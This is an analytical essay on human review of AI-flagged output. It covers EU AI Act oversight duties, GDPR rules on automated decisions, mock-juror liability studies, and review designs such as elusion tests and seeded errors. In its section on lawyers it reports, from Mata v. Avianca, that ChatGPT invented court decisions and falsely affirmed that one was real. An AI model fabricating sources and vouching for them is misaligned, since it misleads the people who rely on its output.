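Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk itself. They also argue that focusing on providers does too little about causes in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. For example, a vendor can explain automation bias well but have no say in whether the doctor gets three minutes or 30 seconds for each letter.

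### What the hospital has to provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers reviewers' working conditions through the duties it places on deployers. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and report the problem. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

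Whether checking only flagged passages would satisfy Article 26 depends a good deal on the provider's instructions. A hospital that asks doctors to check only the highlights is not following instructions that require a doctor to read every letter in full. If the instructions treat checking the highlights as a complete review, the hospital can follow them and still send out a letter with the wrong dose. The deployer is otherwise free to decide how to use its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

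The article does not mention time, but "necessary support" could reasonably include it, since a doctor with 30 seconds can hardly use her competence or authority. The logs could help settle what happened in a particular case, but only if the system records what the reviewer opened. Keeping the logs for six months may also be too short if a patient's injury comes to light later.

Neither article applies yet. The amending regulation postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. High-risk systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

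The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to research on automation bias, and there is still time to do that.

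Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission must issue guidelines on both articles, but Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that guidelines on the obligations for high-risk systems were still to come. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14, based on the 2024 text. The Act itself does not settle whether it is enough for a hospital to check only the highlights.

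### When a human decision counts as human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is a typical example. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Otherwise, the organisation has to involve a human in the decision.

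Europe's data protection authorities set out the usual test for meaningful human review in guidelines they revised in February 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a "token gesture". If an employee routinely applies the system's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

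In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, had argued that the lender made the decision. An organisation therefore cannot rely only on having a person at the end of the process, because how much that person's judgement affects the outcome also matters.

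Suppose a benefits office uses AI to assess applications and flags the doubtful parts of each file. An official who has the whole file and regularly departs from the AI's recommendation probably meets the test, but one who reads only the flagged entries would struggle to meet the requirement to consider all the relevant data. The office could argue that the flagged entries are the only relevant data, but it would need evidence that the flagger rarely misses anything that would change the decision.

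Triage is riskier still, because if the office automatically rejects applications the AI considers clear-cut, no human has decided those cases, however carefully officials read the rest. The office would need one of the exceptions. If the office automatically grants the clear cases and has officials read every possible refusal, it is much less likely to face a challenge, since few people contest a decision in their favour.

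Article 22 protects people from certain decisions but does not set a general standard for checking AI output. It probably does not cover the discharge letter, which only informs another doctor's decision, and it does not apply to most code review.

### Lawyers who signed invented citations

Judges have been much less tolerant of selective checking when lawyers cite court decisions invented by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline, the passenger's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it made up several decisions. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cited decisions.

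In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He fined them partly for standing by the invented decisions after the court and the airline's lawyers questioned them, not only for failing to check.

LoDuca's position was the closest to the doctor's, because he approved a text he had not written and relied on someone else to have checked it. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, his signature certified that the legal arguments had support, to the best of his knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". As written, the rule leaves room for targeted review, since a lawyer could argue that it was reasonable to check only the citations a tool had marked as doubtful.

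In September 2025, a California appeal court applying the state's own rules made that argument almost impossible to sustain. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions in a lawyer's opening brief were made up. The lawyer said he had used ChatGPT to improve his draft, then used other AI tools to check it for errors. He had not read the final text before filing it. The court fined him $10,000 and stated that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified".

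The duty therefore covers every citation, whether or not a tool flagged it. If the other AI tools had flagged five quotations and the lawyer had corrected only those, he would still have broken the rule by leaving the rest unread. The court in effect treated him as answerable for the whole output.

A rule this strict is easier to justify for citations than for most AI output. A lawyer can check in minutes whether a decision exists, and can usually ask for more time or decline to sign, while a hospital doctor may be able to do neither. Opposing counsel also has a strong incentive to look up the citations, flagged or not, so the lawyer who signs knows that someone may question any of them. A family doctor who receives a discharge letter has no such incentive to look for mistakes in it.

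### Mock jurors and the missed flag

In an American malpractice case, lay jurors often decide whether a doctor took reasonable care. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how AI affects that judgement. They had 1,334 members of the public read about a patient who was harmed after a radiologist missed either bleeding in the brain (652 participants) or cancer (682 participants) on a scan.

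The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share in each version who sided with the patient:

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and is wrong on 1% of the scans it passes as normal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
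| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had correctly flagged the problem, participants were more likely to find against the radiologist, by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

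The radiologist benefited little, if at all, when the AI had also missed the problem. Compared with the version without AI, the difference was six points for the brain bleed, which could easily be chance, and under two points for the cancer. "Nothing flagged it" was therefore a poor defence with these participants.

Information about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case the effect was only six or seven points, and with roughly 136 people reading each version, a difference that small may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the results may differ between the cases because of how serious participants thought each condition was.

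Bernstein thinks that people tend to see AI as "magic", and that learning its error rates makes them more forgiving of humans. That fits the result for false flags, but the effect of the 1% figure has another possible explanation. If an AI that is wrong on only 1% of the scans it passes also passed this one, the bleed was probably hard to see, and the radiologist looks less careless. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some participants that the AI is wrong on 10% of the scans it passes. They should sympathize with the radiologist more than participants told 1% if Bernstein is right, and less if the other explanation is.

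Jurors can also be too impressed by a figure of 1%, because an AI with a rate that low may still miss a large share of real abnormalities, for example in breast screening.

### One reading or two

The same group's next study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the brain bleed case again. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded there was no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again after learning of the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times.

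AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two readings. The second figure is close to the 56% who found against the radiologist in the earlier study when no AI was used. Reading first without the flag appears to have removed most or all of the AI penalty, even though the radiologist missed the bleed both times.

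The researchers did not test why. Participants may have thought that two readings showed more effort, or they may have taken the first, independent reading as evidence that the radiologist had formed an opinion and had not just brushed off a warning. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* mentions the possibility that a single reading looks like passive deference to the machine, but that explanation fits poorly when the radiologist has just overruled it.

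The experiment also leaves open whether two readings would protect a doctor when the AI has flagged nothing, as with statement 23. In an interview for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said that a second reading takes time but seems to reduce legal risk, a trade-off for each practice to settle.

Both studies used short written cases, not trials. Real jurors hear expert witnesses for each side and discuss the case before they decide. Even if they find that the radiologist failed in the duty of care, the patient must also show that the failure caused the harm. The percentages therefore predict verdicts poorly, though differences between versions of the same case are more informative. Written cases are still one of the few ways to study the question, because most malpractice claims end in confidential settlements, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical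 workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out. Those settlements presumably depend in part on what the lawyers expect a jury to think.

### Do medical experts judge differently?

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In 2023 and 2024, it presented the same case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, who might be less impressed by AI than the public.

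In the case, a cancer patient was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the physician had either followed or rejected that advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

The researchers' main finding is that all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the AI's advice than to reject it when the AI recommended the standard dose. That comparison mixes two things, because a physician who rejected this advice also gave an unusual dose. Sorting the average ratings by the dose the patient received separates them:

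| Dose given | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In every group and for both doses, the average rating was lower when the physician went against the AI. Among Americans, the gap was about 0.4 points for both doses. German physicians mainly objected to a non-standard dose given against the AI's advice, rating it almost 0.8 points lower than when the AI had advised it. The gaps for German adults with the non-standard dose and for German physicians with the standard dose were too small to rule out chance.

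Although the case concerns treatment advice and contains no flags, it suggests that the AI penalty is not limited to radiology or to American jurors, and that medical training does not remove it. The physicians still gave fairly high ratings in every version, so they did not regard disagreeing with an AI as unreasonable in itself.

### The pull towards the flags

These results give a cautious reviewer a reason to favour the flagged parts, because jurors may judge a doctor much more harshly for overruling a correct flag than for missing an error that nothing flagged. In the *NEJM AI* study, the difference was 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 15 for the cancer. Telling participants the AI's error rates still left differences of about 15 and 17 points, respectively. The effect on reviewers is an inference, since none of the experiments measured how doctors respond to the threat of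 a lawsuit.

In the discharge letter, two of the five flagged statements are wrong, compared with one of the 35 unflagged ones, so checking a flagged statement is 14 times as likely to find an error. Suppose the doctor also cares about her chance of losing a lawsuit over an error she misses, and takes that chance from the mock jurors (73% if the error was flagged and 50% if it was not, or 79% and 64%). By a rough calculation, checking a flagged statement would then be 17 to 20 times as valuable to her as checking an unflagged one. Fear of blame adds to the existing imbalance, whether or not the flagged errors are the ones that would hurt the patient most.

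The pull toward the highlights should be weak if she has enough time. Mock jurors judged a radiologist whose AI had missed the problem about as harshly as one with no AI, so she has nearly as much reason to check statement 23 as she would without the tool. If she has only three minutes, though, each extra minute on a highlight leaves less time for the other 35 statements. A highlight may also leave a record of a warning that a patient's lawyer could use, while a missed error in unhighlighted text leaves no such record.

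The penalty could also affect how she handles a false flag. Suppose the tool highlights a correct dose and she confirms it against the record. Leaving it alone means disagreeing with the tool, and she may worry about having to defend that later. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both mock-jury studies, told Penn State that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". He expects this to lead to unnecessary scans and follow-up tests for patients. Similarly, a doctor checking a discharge letter might change a correct statement, or spend several minutes documenting why she left it unchanged.

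A hospital could reduce the penalty by telling a court how often the tool flags correct statements and how often it misses errors. But if its doctors review only flagged statements, the hospital will not know how often the tool misses errors.

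## How can a review be designed so that unflagged parts still get checked?

A hospital that uses flags has to get its doctors to read the unflagged statements, and it has to find out how many errors remain in them afterwards. Most designs help with only one of these jobs.

### Reading before the flags appear

The simplest remedy is to hide the flags until the reviewer has finished a first reading. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration required this for early computer marks on digital mammograms. Radiologists had to interpret the mammogram before seeing the marks, and to keep any finding of their own that the computer had not marked. They were checking images of real patients, not AI output. Under the approved use of one product, reproduced in Innolitics' *M-Vu Algorithm Engine*, the marks are likewise available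 for review "after completing an initial read".

Radiologists often ignored this order. Zheng, Chough and colleagues (2006), in *Actual versus intended use of CAD systems in the clinical environment*, watched ten experienced radiologists read 635 mammograms during ordinary clinical work. When looking for clusters of calcium specks, which can be an early sign of cancer, most used the marks almost as a pre-screening tool and largely disregarded unmarked areas. When the computer had marked a cluster, the radiologists scanned the full set of images for others less than 15% of the time. Three of the ten did most of the careful searching, and they considered themselves slow.

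By contrast, most of the radiologists often dismissed the software's marks for masses. Nover and colleagues cite research in which the software was more accurate on calcium specks than on masses, so the radiologists seem to have relied on it more where it was more reliable. But they were still skipping the step that could have caught the specks it missed.

Time probably explains part of this. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) cites one study in which looking at the computer marks added 19% to reading time and another in which it raised the time per case from 25 to 45 seconds. In the paper's own data on 1,832 mammograms, each extra mark added about 4% to reading time. For lung scans, *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* suggests that hospitals may have been slow to adopt computer marks because radiologists had to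 read every scan twice.

Regulators and vendors have since moved away from a strict read-first rule. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a non-binding guide to testing such products, covers both marks that appear after a first reading and marks available throughout. One newer product, described in Innolitics' *PowerLook® Tomo Detection Software*, blends its findings into the image and is meant to shorten reading time.

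A German screening system avoids most of the extra time by showing an alert only when the radiologist has passed a scan that the AI rates as highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), the large German study mentioned earlier, reports that radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 of 260,739 scans, or under 1%, and accepted about half. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although every scan had a second reader who might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

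The same system also tags the scans that look least suspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before they are read. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans and 30 seconds on scans that the AI had not classified. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where nobody saw the tags, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans with that tag, or 2.3 per 10,000.

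At the higher rate, the AI group would have found 36 cancers among its normal-tagged scans instead of 20. Chance could just about explain this gap. Radiologists also chose which scans to read with the AI, so those scans may have contained fewer cancers. Even if the tag caused 16 misses, the alerts probably more than made up for them. A hospital worried about neglect could keep the alerts and drop the tag, but it would lose most of the time saved.

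Another design shows flags only on request. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes an experiment in which 31 people searched images and saw the computer's finding only after they had selected a suspicious region. This helped slightly when targets were rare, and the computer's misses did not affect their performance. In the discharge letter, the doctor would click on a statement to see whether the tool had flagged it. Highlights could then not draw her attention away from statement 23, but they also could not alert her to an error she had not suspected.

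The German approach seems the better model for letters. The doctor would read and correct the letter without highlights, and the tool would then show only the doubtful statements she had left unchanged. This might also keep reviewers from converging on the same places, as the developers who started from GPT-4's comments did. If the case came to court, two readings might count in her favour, as they did with the mock jurors. But statement 23 would never trigger an alert, so only her first reading could catch it. Kunar's 2022 experiments gave limited support for relying on that first reading, and a doctor in a hurry can scroll to the end without reading the letter.

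### Random checks

Someone has to check a random sample of the unflagged output to find out what the flagger misses. Lawyers have a well-developed version of this check, called an elusion test. In American lawsuits, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, often from hundreds of thousands of emails, so lawyers run searches and mostly read what the searches return. For the test, they also read a random sample of the null set, which is the documents the searches did not return. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that is relevant. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a ruling in which a court found such a test reasonable and proportionate.

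Suppose the hospital has 10,000 unflagged statements. A doctor checks 300 of them, chosen at random, against the hospital record and finds no errors. If 1% of the 10,000 were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For any random sample without errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

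One percent of 10,000 is 100, so a perfect result still allows for up to about 100 errors, or one in every three letters. This may be acceptable for misspelt clinic names, but not for doses of blood thinner. Ruling out smaller numbers of errors takes far more work:

| Errors among 10,000 statements | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one | Time at half a minute per statement |
|---|---|---|
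| 100 | about 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 10 | about 2,600 | 22 hours |
| 1 | 9,500 | 79 hours |

Random sampling is therefore a poor safeguard against rare, serious errors. The hospital would do better to check every statement of the kinds where an error would be dangerous. If 600 of the 10,000 statements contain a dose, checking those takes five hours, and the random sample can cover the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the person checking the sample finds every error in it. If she finds only half, a clean sample of 300 allows for up to about 200 errors. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so the hospital could mix some flagged statements into the sample, with their highlights removed, to give her more to find. Checking a sample of statements also cannot reveal omissions. To find those, someone has to pick important facts at random from the record and look for each one in the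 letter.

A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how people can misread an elusion test. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents, all ordinary emails, from its null set and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. O2COOL then asked for a new search of the null set, which returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. In his *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro, the court-appointed official handling the dispute, took this as a reason to doubt the test. In July 2023, he ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

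The order was sensible, but the test had not failed. Favro calculated that a rate of 0.08% meant about 530 relevant documents remained among 662,502. Because the sample contained only two, the true number could have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000, so finding another 28 was consistent with the estimate. The sample covered less than half a percent of the null set, so it had about a one in ten chance of including any of those 28. A random sample can estimate how many errors remain, but someone who knows the subject is often better at finding them. If the hospital's sample turns up one outdated dose of blood thinner, the next step should be to search every letter for that drug.

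A low elusion rate, like a low false omission rate in breast screening, is weak evidence about the flagger's recall. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, warns that sampling only the null set can overestimate recall and recommends also sampling documents that people have already reviewed. In the hospital, sampling cases that doctors have already reviewed would also show how often they settle a flag wrongly.

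Random checks won't necessarily change how the doctor reads. They might if she knows beforehand that a colleague may pick any statement from her letters and ask her about it, since the students in the flight experiment checked more when they were accountable for everything. A monthly report that never mentions her letters would not give her that reason to check more.

### Planting known errors

Airports check their security screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials (2026)*, screeners who spot one of these threats learn at once that it was fictional. Those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

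A hospital could plant errors in the same way. Over a month, it might put 20 wrong doses into unflagged statements and have software restore the right dose before any letter goes out. If doctors correct 12 of them, their detection rate is 60%. If they also corrected 60 genuine errors in unflagged statements, there were probably about 100 to begin with, and about 40 went out uncorrected. Because 20 is a small sample, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and the number of uncorrected errors anywhere from roughly 15 to 105.

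This estimate depends on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. A dose of 500 mg is easy to spot when the record has 5 mg, but the error in statement 23 is harder to spot because 10 mg does appear in the record. The hospital should copy its planted errors from mistakes its own tool has made, and vary them so that doctors do not learn to recognize them.

Planting errors also makes targets less rare, which changes the vigilance it is supposed to measure. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, rarity reduces both finds and false alarms, so planted threats should increase both. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists making threats more frequent as one purpose of planting them, along with giving screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

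The 2026 probe experiments tested whether planted targets help people find other rare targets. After a first experiment with scattered probes, later ones tested whether the benefit extends to targets that look different from the probes and whether it depends on feedback. Both questions matter for reviewing letters. For example, research on missed second targets suggests that a doctor who has just caught a planted dosing error may become more alert to doses but miss a wrong diagnosis.

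The size of the distortion depends on how common genuine errors are. At an airport, nearly every threat a screener sees is fake. In the tests by Bedi and colleagues, about one discharge summary in eight had an unsupported sentence that was not flagged. Planting an error in one summary in 50 would raise the share with an unflagged error only from about 12.5% to 14%. The test would then measure the doctors' usual vigilance fairly, but would probably not improve it much.

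### What a flag says, and what its absence says

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested the wording of a computer's message in four experiments with 152 people, none of them radiologists. As in Kunar's earlier work, the images were real mammograms with cancers added by the researchers. This time the message appeared beside the image, so nothing covered the breast tissue.

Each person judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The computer flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and also 90 healthy images, so its recall was 67% and its precision 18%. The experiments differed in the message:

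| Experiment | Message on flagged images | Message on unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed the fewest cancers in the first experiment, and their false alarms did not differ significantly between the four experiments. When every image carried a message, including an explicit all-clear where nothing was flagged, people missed more cancers overall, and the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider.

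The comparison of "present" with "likely" is harder to interpret because the firmer wording made people better at telling cancers from healthy tissue but also widened the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers, as greater reliance on the computer would. In the second experiment, people missed more of the cancers marked "likely" than of those with no message, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. No group worked without messages, so the experiments did not test whether even the best version was better than no computer. One image in ten contained a cancer, a far higher rate than in real screening.

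The finding about all-clears is more useful for a hospital, and acting on it costs almost nothing. The tool should highlight the doubtful statements and leave the others plain, with no green ticks and no banner saying it has checked the letter. It can also display its known weaknesses. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier work in which people relied less on computer marks after hearing that the computer was less accurate. A line at the top of the letter such as "This tool often misses outdated doses" would therefore be better than "five issues found".

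### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. A doctor could falsely claim to have read the letter first, but she cannot easily fake a written answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rated it less favourably than easier designs.

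Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods failed particularly with people who don't much enjoy thinking hard, and these may be the people an organisation most wants to reach. The same summary covers five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone.

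In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people used AI to write text and had to review the AI's plan for it, which is closer to the discharge letter. The prompt about the plan's assumptions was the most effective, and it reduced over-reliance without adding mental load. This suggests that a specific question about the AI's reasoning works better than a general instruction to think carefully.

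For the letter, the tool could leave every dose blank until the doctor enters the figure from the record, with the relevant page open beside the letter. If she types 5 mg and the draft has 10 mg, the tool reports a mismatch. This would probably have caught statement 23, which the flagger missed. The doctor might still copy the outdated 10 mg from the record, as the AI did, but only if she also overlooked the later change.

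The method is too slow to use on all 40 statements, so the hospital has to choose the fields in advance. It is therefore still a targeted review, with a fixed rule instead of the flagger selecting what to check, and it doesn't cover the other fields.

A compulsory approval button is much weaker because it requires no answer. Islam and colleagues had 63 people spend about 15 minutes with a tool that drafts literature reviews and stops at several points for human approval. Afterwards, 35% gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 when rating how much they trusted its summaries without further checking. Those who expected to save more time tended to trust it more (correlation 0.30). The survey did not measure whether anyone had checked the summaries, so it shows only that people can still place a good deal of trust in unchecked text when a tool makes them stop for approval.

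### One person for the flags and another for the rest

A hospital could also have one doctor resolve the flags while a colleague checks a sample of the unflagged statements and answers for the result. This makes someone responsible for the 35 unflagged statements, which no one was when the first doctor was responsible only for the flags. The two jobs have to be separate, because in Skitka's second flight experiment, partners who shared the same monitoring missed as many unannounced events as people working alone.

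Nobody seems to have tested this exact division on AI-written text, but breast screening offers some indirect evidence. For 59% of the women in the AI group of the German study, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The other could not see its results, so no alert or tag could steer that radiologist's attention. This arrangement came about because the radiologists chose their own software, so the study did not test it.

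Independent opinions also produce disagreements that someone has to settle. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved the number of independent human readings, but 38% more scans needed a further opinion. In another evaluation, the increase was 11%.

In cancer screening, Patterson and Kunar advise against giving the unflagged material to junior staff, even though it contains fewer errors. Less experienced readers may depend more on the computer, and would then be more likely to miss a cancer that it had not flagged. The same probably holds for letters. A first-year doctor can check a highlighted dose against the record, but noticing that an unmarked dose is out of date takes more experience.

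### Three months with a review tool

Any of these designs can fail once the work becomes routine. Faas and colleagues followed the eight university tutors mentioned earlier for a whole lecture period, during which students had 2,493 interactions with an AI assistant. The tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week and skipped most of the rest. They called the work "tiring" and "boring", and one no longer wanted to read the conversations.

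After about two months, the researchers added six features to the tool. Tutors most valued a filter for choosing conversations by criteria such as length, and a page for sharing interesting cases with each other. The filter made the job less dull, but when reviewers choose what to read, the conversations they pass over go unchecked. A hospital could let its samplers choose half of their letters, draw the other half at random, and estimate the elusion rate from the random half alone.

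The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed having treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because someone in charge has to decide what the AI should do. Without that decision, an elusion rate means little. When Fox and colleagues had the same sample of notes checked against different standards, the failure rate ranged from 28% to 97%.

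The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many mistakes they caught. It covered eight people and about three weeks with the improved tool, so it is stronger evidence of what wears reviewers down than of what helps.

### Records and honest signatures

A log of which pages the doctor opened, and for how long, is most useful for showing that she did not read something. If she opened a letter with 40 statements and asked for the highlights ten seconds later, she did not read it first. Twenty minutes on the screen is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been on the telephone. Once doctors know that managers look at the times, some will leave the page open without reading it.

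The reviewer should then sign a statement that matches the log. In the dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, an earlier order had required Deal Genius to disclose the size of the null set, the size of the sample and the number of relevant documents in the sample. A discharge letter could follow this model: "I compared the five highlighted statements with the hospital record. I did not check the other 35. In our latest random check of 300 out of 10,000 unflagged statements, we found no errors, so up to about 1% may be wrong."

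Few hospitals would want to send that, and if the wording sounds unacceptable, the practice it describes probably is too. The hospital could then pay for more checking until it was willing to send an accurate description of what was checked.

None of the evidence for these designs comes from doctors checking AI-written letters, so the table gives the nearest available.

| Design | Evidence | Main cost | Failure it addresses |
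|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before flags appear | Mixed in experiments; Zheng and colleagues saw most radiologists skip the first search for calcium specks | A full reading plus a second look | Flags steer the first reading |
| Alerts only after the reviewer has passed an item | 204 cancers diagnosed after alerts in the study by Eisemann and colleagues | A full first reading, then a second look at a few items | The reviewer misses something the flagger caught |
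| Random checks of unflagged parts | Standard practice in lawsuits; little sign that they make reviewers more careful | 2.5 hours per 300 statements, and far more for rare errors | Nobody knows how much the flagger misses |
| Seeded errors | Routine at airports; laboratory work on probes is recent | Software to plant and remove errors, and possibly more false alarms | Nobody knows how much reviewers miss; rare errors slip past |
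| Flags without all-clears | Four experiments by Patterson and Kunar, none with radiologists | Almost none | Reviewers take a missing flag as proof that a part is correct |
| Own answer before the AI's | Worked in some experiments and failed in another | Time for each field, and reviewers' dislike | Reviewers accept a plausible answer without forming their own |
| Separate people for flags and the rest | Indirect, from breast screening | A second experienced person, and disagreements to settle | Nobody answers for the unflagged parts |
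| Logs of what reviewers opened | No direct test | Monitoring of staff, who may learn to game it | Reviewers misremember what they checked |
| Sign-off that states its scope | A court order required similar figures; no test of its effect | Recipients may have to check more themselves | A signature implies more checking than took place |
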